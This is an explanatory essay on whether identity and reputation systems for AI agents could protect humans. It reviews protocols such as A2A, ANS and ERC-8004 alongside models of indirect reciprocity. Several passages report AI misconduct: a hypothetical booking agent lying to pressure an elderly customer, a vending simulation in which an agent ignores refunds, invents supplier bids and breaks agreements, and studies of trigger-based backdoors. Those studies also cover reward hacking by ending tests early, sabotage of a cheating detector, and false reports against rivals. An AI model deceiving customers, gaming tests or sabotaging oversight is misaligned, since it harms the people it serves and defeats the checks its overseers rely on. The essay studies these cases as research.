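# Could identity and reputation systems for AI agents protect humans?

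## What would it mean to make treatment of humans a condition of trust between AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking or hiring other agents. Agents run by strangers increasingly do business with one another, and each side has to decide whether the other will deliver. To help with that decision, companies and researchers are building identity systems, which let an agent prove who runs it or which tests it passed, and reputation systems, which record what it did in earlier deals. So far these systems mostly serve the parties to the deal. They might also protect people if agents refused to deal with any agent that had cheated or harmed a human, even one that had always kept its deals with other agents.

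### A travel agent's choice

Suppose a traveller asks A, a software travel agent, for a flight to Lisbon. A cannot issue tickets, so it has to hire a booking agent. B offers the seat for £188 and C offers it for £200. B has completed thousands of bookings without losing one, but its record includes a complaint. Some weeks earlier, an elderly woman asked B for a fare she could cancel, because she was waiting for a hospital to schedule her operation. B falsely told her that only one seat remained and that the price would rise within minutes, then sold her a non-refundable ticket. When the hospital gave her a date, she had to cancel the trip and lost £310.

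The traveller is A's principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. B's principal is a ticket agency that sells airline seats. A and B are each other's counterparties, the two sides of the transaction. The elderly woman has no part in this transaction, and B will very probably deliver the traveller's ticket. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) uses almost the same example to argue that an agent buying a plane ticket should know the seller's reputation and look out for hidden costs, which present agents have no mechanism to track. Reputation in that example protects the buyer's money, whereas in the case of A and B it would protect the elderly woman, a stranger to the buyer.

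Before A can use B's record, it has to confirm that it is dealing with B and not an impostor. It can do this with a digital signature. B's operator keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. B computes a signature from each message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and in practice nobody can forge one without the private key. If someone alters the message in transit, for example by changing a price, the check fails. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signs its web requests this way. A signature proves where a message came from and that it arrived intact, but not that its contents are true.

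A credential is a signed statement about an agent that others can check. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how agents use one. A marketplace (the issuer) signs a statement that a seller's agent has completed its sales. The seller's agent (the holder) stores the statement, and a later buyer's agent (the verifier) checks the signature. The buyer's agent should believe the statement only as far as it trusts the marketplace.

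Reputation is a public record of past conduct that others use to decide whether to deal with an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is the private threshold that each hiring party sets for the task at hand. A might accept B for a £188 seat but reject it for a £9,000 cruise. The paper also sketches a tamper-proof ledger with an entry for every finished task, covering success or failure, resources used, deadlines, constraints, and quality as judged by the party who delegated the task. In the sale to the elderly woman, that party was the ticket agency, which wanted seats sold, and B sold one on time, so the entry would show no faults. The paper also suggests a safety score for following predefined protocols, which could include a rule about the treatment of customers if someone wrote one.

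The last basic term is attestation, which is evidence, often produced by hardware, that a particular program is running unaltered. If an auditor tested version 4 of B's software in March, attestation could assure A that it is now dealing with version 4. But version 4 may have treated elderly customers badly all along, and attestation would not reveal that.

### What the norms could contain

A human-protective norm is a rule about how agents treat people. Some of these rules are easy to check. An agent should disclose that it is an AI, and a transcript shows whether it did. It should honour refunds, and payment records show whether it did. It should stop when an authorised person tells it to, and a tester can try this out.

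Current agents do not reliably document even these. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, and four that act autonomously documented none. (These are counts of what developers publish; an agent may behave better than its paperwork.)

Refunds are also a current concern. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran a vending-machine business for a year. It reached a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. It also invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test includes customers who demand refunds but scores the agent only on its final balance, so paying a refund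 lowers the score. One simulation is weak evidence of how agents would run real shops, but plenty of real businesses will give their agents a similar goal.

Consumer law already governs some of the ways firms' agents treat people. In March 2026, Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published guidance for firms called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The guidance mentions refunds among the jobs that firms give to agents and says a firm is responsible if its agent breaks the law, much as it is for an employee. It also advises firms to tell customers when they use an agent and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A trust scheme between agents could therefore take many of its rules from consumer law. It would add a second penalty, lost business, which could take effect before a regulator acts.

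Other norms are harder to check. An auditor who wants to confirm that an agent deleted a customer's medical details after use has to establish that no copy exists. Checking whether an agent told the truth requires knowing the relevant facts. The rule against manipulation is the hardest to check. If only one seat really had remained, B could have pressed the woman just as hard using only true statements, and whether that counts as salesmanship or exploitation depends on what B knew about her and how she was likely to react.

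Suppose B had said at the start that it was an AI. It would then have passed all three checkable norms, because it refused the refund in line with the terms of the fare and nobody authorised told it to stop. A record limited to those norms would have caught some bad agents but missed B, unless someone compared its claim about the last seat with the airline's inventory.

### Where the proposals come from

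In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one session with one user. They chose instances rather than products because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one. An ID would hold an identifier and attributes such as earlier incidents, certifications, the developer's description of the system, and links to any agents that created the instance or that it created. An AI personal assistant could check another agent's ID and refuse to work with it if it seemed risky.

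For that to work, A needs to know that B's ID arrived unaltered, that its stated author wrote it, that it belongs to this instance of B, and that the author deserves trust. Existing cryptography helps with the first three. Even a trusted author can make mistakes. Chan and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what information would justify turning an agent away. They recommend only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services.

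People appear in this proposal mainly as possible victims of crime. In one scenario, a user sets up an agent to run telephone scams, the agent creates sub-agents to make the calls, and police follow the links between IDs back to the user. The other scenarios involve agents that malfunction or that an attacker has compromised. The paper also picks out two settings for ID requirements, contact with humans and large payments.

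*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) placed IDs within a larger set of tools. One is identity binding, which links an agent to a person or organisation that can be held legally responsible. This involves confirming the identity and then attaching it to the agent. An intermediary can keep the name sealed until someone has a claim. Binding helps humans directly because it gives the woman with the useless ticket someone to sue.

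Another tool, certification, is the closest the paper comes to making safeguards a condition of trust. Certificates could warn agents not to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. Chan and colleagues reason that an agent cut off from others can do less damage. They add that if counterparties prefer agents with certificates for "prosocial properties", developers have a reason to build such agents, which could start a race to the top.

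But their examples are mostly about reliability between agents. The prosocial property they mention is the use of mechanisms for cooperation. They suggest that a certificate could cover which tools the agent can reach, how capable it is, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive information. The handling of sensitive information affects people directly, and limits on autonomy affect them indirectly, through human oversight. They also cite the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that the sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A certificate for kindness to customers would also attract untrustworthy applicants if nobody checked their claims.

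Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose similar tools to address a different concern. They argue that general intelligence might first emerge from a network of narrower agents trading skills, with no single system to test, and that safety work should therefore shape the market in which those agents trade. To enter, an agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. It would also have to meet baseline requirements, including resistance to attack and a reliable way for authorised overseers to stop it. If an agent breached trust, the market could revoke its credentials, freeze its deposits and flag its history for investigation.

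An agent would also put up money as a stake before taking on high-consequence work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the stake would go to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates to command a higher price because safety checks cost money and careless agents could undercut careful ones.

Two of these measures protect humans directly: the power to stop an agent, and compensation when the harmed party is a person. Most of the others guard against systemic problems such as collusion or cascading failures. In the worked example of a tax on harmful side effects, one agent fills a shared database with redundant text, and the harm falls on other agents, whose searches become slower and worse.

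B would lose the stake even if no other agent cared about the elderly woman, because the overseer takes the money. Warnings, certificates and reputations punish B only if agents like A act on them. Making treatment of humans central to such a system therefore requires few new parts: records and certificates with different contents, and counterparties willing to use them.

### Four conditions

For B to lose business over its conduct, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to B and record it truthfully, and B has to be worse off because of the record.

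The woman in the example complained, but she could easily have stayed silent. She knew she had lost £310 but could not see that the plane had forty empty seats. Many harms of this kind look to the victim like bad luck or her own mistake.

Tying the harm to B can also be difficult. Six of the 30 agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. The instance of B that sold the ticket probably ended with the conversation, so A will see the complaint only if it is attached to B's software or its owner. An owner who can easily register a new identity can leave the complaint behind. If the ticket agency told B to push non-refundable fares, the complaint should count against the agency too. Tomašev and colleagues want audits that distinguish an agent's own failures from malicious instructions.

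Truthful recording matters because C has a motive to invent complaints about B. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested reporting between agents in three simulated settings: social-media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Each setting had equal numbers of rule-abiding and misaligned agents, and any report immediately removed its target. Some of the misaligned agents came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and rule-abiding agents were removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, presumably because overfishing by others hurt them too. The best of the improved designs tracked each agent's reliability and punished repeated false reports more heavily.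 It halved the rate of wrongful removals while catching as many misaligned agents. Better design can therefore reduce the problem, at least in simulation, but an honest B would have been worse off with the simple reporting system than with none.

The first three conditions also determine how much business B must lose for pressure to be unprofitable. Let *g* be what B's owner gains from each pressured sale, *L* the business B loses for each one that reaches the record, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ the chances that someone notices a case, ties a noticed case to B, and then records it truthfully. Pressure stops being profitable only when *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *L* is greater than *g*. As an invented example, if each chance is one half and the gain is £40, only one pressured sale in eight reaches the record, and that one must lose B more than £320 in business. The loss would have to come from agents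 like A, each paying £12 extra to book with C because B pressured a customer the agent's own principal will never meet.

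## Why would one agent care how another treats humans?

In the travel example, A would have to spend £12 of its principal's money to avoid an agent that would very probably serve that principal well. Biologists have long studied the related question of why people help strangers who will never be able to repay them. One of their answers is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a record of helping others, so a good record is worth making sacrifices for. The theory explains how records can keep strangers cooperating, but it is much less clear why those records should include how an agent treated the elderly woman.

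### The donation game

The standard model pairs players at random. One of them, the donor, can pay a cost *c* (say £10) to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit *b* (say £40). If the donor refuses, both get nothing. The donor does best in a single encounter by refusing, but players who take both roles equally often would all be better off if everyone helped than if everyone refused.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, simulated 100 players, each with a public score that started at zero, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. Each player helped only those whose score reached the player's own threshold. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by one tenth of what the recipient gained. Each generation had 125 random pairings, so a player had two or three encounters and almost never met the same partner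 twice. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring, who inherited their threshold. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero, so they helped anyone with a score of zero or higher and refused everyone else.

Records only work if partners see them. Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose that donors help everyone except those they know to be bad. A player that stops helping saves the cost of helping, *c*, each time it is the donor. Each time it is the recipient, it loses the benefit of being helped, *b*, with probability *q*. Refusing to help therefore leaves the player worse off when *q* × *b* is greater than *c*, or *q* > *c*/*b*. If helping costs £10 and the benefit is £40, donors must know the record more than a quarter of the time.

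Image scoring has a flaw, though. A player who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, exactly as the cheat did. The score, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out, cannot separate punishment from exploitation. Players then have a motive to help everybody, cheats included. When Nowak and Sigmund let strategies mutate occasionally, indiscriminate helpers spread by chance among the discriminating ones, defectors came back to live off them, discriminating players drove out the defectors, and the cycle started again. (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), which has language models play this game, calls the indiscriminate helpers second-order free riders, because they leave the punishing to others.)

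In 2004 the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for better norms. In their model, every player was either good or bad, and the judgment of a donor depended on the donor's standing, the recipient's standing and what the donor did. There are 256 ways of judging and 16 ways of acting, which combine to make 4,096 possible norms. Eight of them, now called the leading eight, kept cooperation nearly complete and could not be displaced by a few players acting differently.

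*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the eight have in common. Good players help good players and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad. A good player may refuse to help a bad one without penalty, and a bad player can become good again by helping a good one.

The eight disagree about a good player who helps a bad one. Four of them, including one known as stern judging, count the helper as bad too. The other four still count the helper as good. In the donation game the lenient version is enough, because refusing a cheat saves the donor £10. In a market, refusing usually costs money, and here A has to pay C £12 more. Under a lenient norm, A is allowed to avoid B but has no reason to. Something like stern judging would give A a reason, because other agents would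 mark A down for doing business with B. To do that, they would need to know whom A does business with.

Glynatsi and colleagues also calculated that, under the simplest of these norms, a good reputation is worth exactly *b*, one extra round of help. If a share *μ* of all verdicts is wrong, an agent gains by helping as long as (1 − 2*μ*) × *b* is greater than *c*. In the £10 and £40 example, cooperation would survive up to 37.5% wrong verdicts. That is a generous margin, but a bad reporting system could produce more errors than that. In two of Ye and Steinhardt's settings, false reports remove honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. Good conduct then makes almost no difference to an agent's standing, so hardly any benefit would be large enough to make it worthwhile.

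Players also have to value future payoffs. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that when records are nearly always visible, all eight norms can last if the weight players give to those payoffs exceeds *c*/*b*. In its simulations, players who began by never helping anyone could learn each of the eight norms.

### Where humans drop out

Everyone in these models takes turns giving and receiving help. A record matters because a player who refuses to help today will need help tomorrow from someone who has heard about the refusal. The elderly woman can take her business elsewhere, and B then loses one customer. But she has none of the things B needs from other agents, so she cannot withhold them.

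A norm that protects humans is mathematically possible. Suppose every agent treats agent B as bad once it has cheated a human. If B gains *g* by cheating, and later loses *b* if a partner knows about it, which happens with probability *q*, then cheating is unprofitable when *q* × *b* is greater than *g*. This norm could be about as stable as the leading eight. But a norm that counts only how agents treat each other could be too, and under that norm B's owner keeps *g*. These models show which norms would last once everyone follows them, but not which norm a population will adopt. If owners chose purely for profit, they would choose the norm that ignores how agents treat humans.

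A therefore needs another reason to take into account what happened to her. Its principal might tell it to. Her complaint might be evidence of a danger to A's own booking. Or the same rules might protect both her and A, in which case an agent that breaks them threatens both.

### Agents that follow instructions

The traveller could tell A not to buy from sellers that mislead their customers. A then avoids B whether or not doing so is advantageous, and this requires no assumptions about what agents want for themselves. It is the most direct of the three links, and it is available now.

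Its weakness is that principals have to pay for it. Under the previous section's invented figures, B has to lose more than £320 in business for each case that reaches the record. If B earns £8 on an ordinary booking, it takes more than 40 refusals to impose that loss. If each refusal costs the traveller an extra £12, the travellers together spend over £480 to punish one recorded case. If the threat alone persuades B's owner to drop the sales tactic, B becomes acceptable again and nobody pays the extra £12. But every traveller would prefer the others to do the refusing, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

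A rule that applies to many agents at once avoids some of this. A developer could make it the default for every copy of A, a large employer could write it into its travel policy, or a legislature could require it. Banking has a precedent, which law professor Peter Salib mentions in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview for a podcast on AI risk. Regulators require banks to know who their customers are, and a suspected money launderer can be blacklisted. A bank turns such customers away even when their business would be profitable and the victims of the original crime are strangers to the bank.

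### A complaint as a warning

A might also take an interest in the woman for selfish reasons, if agents that cheat humans are more likely to cheat other agents too. Suppose that 10% of booking agents are dishonest, and that over a year 30% of the dishonest ones draw a complaint from a human customer, compared with 3% of the honest ones. Of 1,000 agents, 30 of the 100 dishonest ones and 27 of the 900 honest ones would have a complaint. An agent with a complaint would therefore have about a 53% chance of being dishonest (30 out of 57), up from 10%.

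Now suppose that dishonest agents draw complaints at the same 3% rate as honest ones, perhaps because they cheat only other agents. Then 3 dishonest and 27 honest agents have a complaint, so an agent with a complaint still has a 10% chance of being dishonest. A therefore learns nothing about an agent's honesty from a complaint and has no reason to care about it.

Even if there is a 53% chance that B is dishonest, avoiding B may not be worth £12. Suppose a dishonest agent loses the buyer's whole fare in one booking out of twenty and an honest agent never does. On a £188 ticket, an agent with a complaint then costs A's principal about £4.95 in expected losses, and one without a complaint costs about 70p. The £4.25 difference is less than £12, so A should still book with B.

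B also has thousands of completed bookings. Under the same assumptions, a dishonest agent would complete 100 bookings without a failure less than 1% of the time, so after 100 clean bookings the 53% also drops below 1%. B may still cheat elderly women, but A now has good evidence that it does not cheat travel agents. Complaints from humans are most useful to A when an agent is new or a deal is unlike those on its record. For example, a £9,000 cruise might be the first sale on which B would gain by cheating the buyer.

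All of this depends on an invented gap between 30% and 3%. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned from one narrow training task spreads to unrelated tasks, give some idea of whether a real gap exists. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of them in favour of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model's rate was much lower on a broader set of questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as bad in both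 cases, so the willingness to deceive a user seems to be what spread.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar result in more realistic conditions. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early so that it reported success. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated tests of misalignment. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

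These results support the idea of a general tendency toward bad conduct, at least in models that picked up a bad habit in training. But neither experiment measured how the models treat business partners. Ye and Steinhardt came closer to measuring this. They found that training on bad advice and insecure code was enough to make their agents file false reports against competitors, though the agents seldom did so in the fishery.

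Both teams also found cases where a model's behavior in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. Betley and colleagues trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. If the trigger were the presence of a human customer, other agents would see only good behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues put their model through ordinary safety training based on chats. It then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in agentic work, so the satisfaction of human customers would not have predicted how it treated partners. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

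B probably behaves selectively too, though this requires no hidden trigger. The ticket agency may never deal with the elderly woman again, while travel agents like A send it bookings every day, so its owner has a motive to cheat her and treat them well. Complaints from humans are therefore a poor warning about agents that do what a calculating owner wants, though they are useful for identifying agents that went wrong in training.

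### The same law for everyone

A might have another reason to care if B's treatment of the woman threatened the rules that A itself relies on. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared choosing which robots to build, when those robots would be far more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their property, whatever else the locals value. Hanson argued that if robots keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings. *Seek Peace, Not Values* restates his view and adds that trade, contract, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

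Hanson's argument requires robots and humans to share the same law, but his short piece does not explain why robots would not keep one law for themselves and another for us. Guive Assadi gives a reason in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, and he wants future AIs to have the right to earn wages and own property. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would likewise have reason to fear an AI that robbed humans.

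In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi cites as historical evidence the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private property after 1917, when he says industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation did not cause all of the fall, but few economists would dispute that people invest less when they expect their property to be taken.

Assadi and Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, debated whether an AI would see the robbery of humans as a sign that it might be next. Filan suggested that AIs could take property only from those doing no valuable work. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will later be obsolete and have savings to protect, so it should oppose any such rule. Filan then noted that humans could spare pigs to set a good example for future AIs, but don't. Assadi answered that most people have never considered this, whereas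 AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan pointed out that most of the people he knows of who work on AI risk have considered it and still aren't vegetarians.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the argument outright. It says that AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradiction, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he is a thief. It adds that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they would not need to guess from past conduct who is a thief. Assadi doubts that they could do this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

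Human history is not very encouraging on this question. Slavery lasted for generations in the United States alongside secure property rights for free citizens. Assadi discusses the removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, which broke federal treaties with them. He argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously. But those tribes were outsiders too. His argument requires settlers to have started worrying about their own property rights, and his example gives no sign that they did.

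He says his claim fails if one AI comes to dominate all the others, if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules, or if they can agree on property rights for AIs only. He considers it most plausible where many kinds of AI develop gradually inside the existing economy.

A shared law can work for booking agents even if they have no such fear. Suppose the authority that hears the woman's complaint can also suspend B's business. A traveller who holds one of B's tickets might then lose the fare because of how B treated the woman. If A estimates a 7% chance of that, the expected loss on a £188 ticket is about £13, and C becomes the better choice. B's treatment of humans then matters to A because, like B's solvency, it affects the risk of losing the fare.

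Salib argues in his interview with AXRP that reputation matters a lot in the economy but builds on law. When it works without law, he says, it is usually in small, close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first even though both would lose from the conflict. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. A court could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since no court would be left afterwards, but it could enforce a small deal, such as computing time in exchange for medical research. A long series of small deals would give both sides something to lose.

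### If humans have little left to offer

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that reciprocity would protect people for long. A rational agent returns favours when it expects to gain. He argues that once AIs are far more capable than any human, they will gain little from working with us, just as people gain little from working with ravens. AIs might still gain from working with one another, so reciprocity could flourish among them while excluding humans, the same gap as in the donation game.

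Salib's reply is comparative advantage. Suppose the best tax lawyer in the world bills $2,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. A tax preparer would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should hire the preparer, because doing the return herself would cost her $1,000 in lost fees. Very capable AIs might hire humans for the same reason, even if they were better at every task. Trade can therefore be worthwhile despite a large difference in ability, but the example assumes that the lawyer's time is scarce. If she could run a copy of herself for $5 an hour, the preparer would have to charge less than that, and $5 an hour may not be enough to live on. Salib concedes that if humans and AIs could both foresee a date soon when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would have reason to fight before it arrived.

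Assadi's argument applies even if humans are not useful, as long as they own things under a law that AIs also depend on. This makes it less vulnerable to Hendrycks's objection but more vulnerable to the objection about the hen.

Hendrycks's condition does not currently hold. The traveller's money pays for the ticket, and the ticket agency can replace B at any time. An agent that follows its principal's instructions doesn't need anything from the woman in return for protecting her. The objection becomes serious if agents acquire their own resources or if their principals can no longer direct them. Agents might also leave human-run markets for their own networks.

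*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, imagines an AI that promises humanity a good future in exchange for being allowed to grow into a superintelligence. Humans sometimes keep their word even when it no longer benefits them. The supplement explains this as a shortcut of evolution, because a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate when a reputation is at stake. It argues that there is no reason to expect training to produce the same shortcut in an AI, and that no one could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. It adds that even if the AI could bind itself, humans could not tell a real commitment from a false one.

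Researchers at the institute MIRI compare such an AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Two AIs might be able to check each other the way a mechanic checks a car, by reading each other's code, and cooperate based on what they find. MIRI has proved that simple programs can do this.

The argument is about superintelligence, and the authors accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals. Still, their car dealer is a fair description of B, which deals honestly with travel agents but cheats an elderly woman who can't check how many seats are left. Unlike the humans in their scenario, she could get help from an auditor with access to the airline's inventory, much as a car buyer might bring a mechanic.

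## What do today's agent identity systems certify?

An auditor's finding about B would protect other customers only if agents like A could find it and check that it was genuine. Several systems now exist for passing such information between agents, though many were still drafts in December 2026. So far these systems mostly establish who runs an agent, what it can do and whether someone authorised it to pay.

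### Agent Cards

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over work. Each agent's operator puts a file called an Agent Card at a fixed location on the operator's website. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, lists the card's contents as the agent's name, description and version, the organisation behind it, how to connect and log in, and its skills, with example requests for each. Google Cloud's list of fields for an earlier version is similar and includes none for complaints or past conduct.

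Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol has been fixed since March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it. In August, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted only 65 organisations that publish a card. Software that follows the standard could read only ten of those cards.

The ticket agency writes B's card, and nobody is required to check it. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis which found that a malicious agent could exaggerate its abilities on its card and win most of the available work without lying about its identity. An operator can sign the card, which exposes later tampering, such as an attacker replacing the connection address. But as Ghumare points out, a client that has verified the signature still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed the card.

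### Domain names and a public log

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to an internet domain. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) give the example of a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster could register a similar domain and get a valid web certificate for it, so the payment agent needs better proof that it has found the real supplier.

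Under ANS, a registrar first confirms that the applicant controls the domain. It then arranges an ordinary web certificate for the domain and a second certificate that covers both the domain and the version number of the agent's software. Any change to the software requires a new version number and a new certificate. The registrar records each registration, renewal and withdrawal in a transparency log, a public list in which nobody can alter old entries unnoticed.

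The log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the data changes. The log's operator hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one is left, and signs that final hash. To prove that B's entry is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a log of a million entries. A combines them with the hash of B's entry and checks that the result matches the signed hash.

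All this proves which version of B its owner declared, and when, but not that B is running that version. Jared Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, a domain seller that contributed to ANS, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026) that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. But the monitors in the April draft only compare an agent's published documents with the log, and the draft leaves proof about the running program to future work. If the ticket agency changed B's sales script without registering a new version, the log would not show the change.

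The draft also states that the registrar does not judge whether an agent behaves well. Courtney and colleagues leave that to outside auditors and to scoring services, which would use transaction records, settlement rates and disputes.

The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS, and by November it had taken on the project. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the specifications as drafts, but developers can already run the software. GoDaddy offers a search page that shows each registered agent's name, description, verification status and capabilities.

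### The company behind the agent

Controlling a domain is weak evidence of being a particular company. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and regulators already use, is stronger evidence. Its public record gives a company's official name, address and entry in the national company register. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and also offers a digitally signed version, the vLEI. All vLEI credentials ultimately depend on GLEIF's approval, which makes it the root of trust. GLEIF approves issuers, who check companies and give them credentials. A company can then issue credentials to its staff showing that they may act for it.

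ANS has an optional field for the LEI. If the ticket agency fills it in, a scoring service can combine the records of all the agency's agents across domains. If the agency leaves it blank, it can start a new agent on a new domain, and the complaint about B may not be linked to the new agent. The LEI does not record how the company treats its customers.

### Registries on a blockchain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain jointly so that no single owner can rewrite it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the system from its launch in January 2026 until mid-May. By then it had more than 170,000 registered agents across three blockchains.

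The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing it. The owner can sell the token, and the agent with it. The reputation registry lets clients post a score with two tags they choose, such as "uptime" or "successRate". An agent's owner and operators may not rate it. A client can withdraw a score, but the original stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later version of the text, suggests that an agent might use a reply to show that it had paid a refund. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as having someone else rerun a job. It was not yet operating on the main networks when the study ended.

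The standard already allows clients to be human, so the elderly woman could give B a low score and tag it "misled customer". She would need a blockchain account and would usually pay a small fee. Her tag would affect only agents whose owners had told them to look for it. C could also post the same complaint without having bought anything. Xiong and colleagues found so many coordinated fake reviews that they do not consider the registry usable as a trust signal in its current form.

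A proposed extension, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100 based on five types of check. The checks concern the agent's security, so B could get an excellent score.

### Proof that a person agreed to pay

Payment companies are concerned instead with whether the customer really authorised what an agent bought. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords, announced that it would develop standards for how agents log in and pay on behalf of users (FIDO Alliance, 2026). It started from two existing designs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. AP2 now covers purchases made while the user is away. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows advance instructions to buy concert tickets the moment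 they go on sale. The FIDO specifications are still in development, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. People from Visa and Mastercard chair the alliance's payments group.

Of these systems, the payment schemes protect people most directly. They can show that an agent spent more than its user allowed, or that a shop charged for something nobody ordered. But the elderly woman authorised her purchase because she believed B's claim that only one seat remained, so a signed record of her consent would mainly help the ticket agency defend itself.

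She would have been better off sending her own agent with a signed instruction to buy only a fare she could cancel. If that agent had bought a non-refundable ticket, the mismatch would have been on record. But the mismatch would have counted against her agent unless the record also included what B had told it.

### Work at the standards bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. The April draft of ANS is one of these. It expires on 15 October 2026 and is not an IETF standard.

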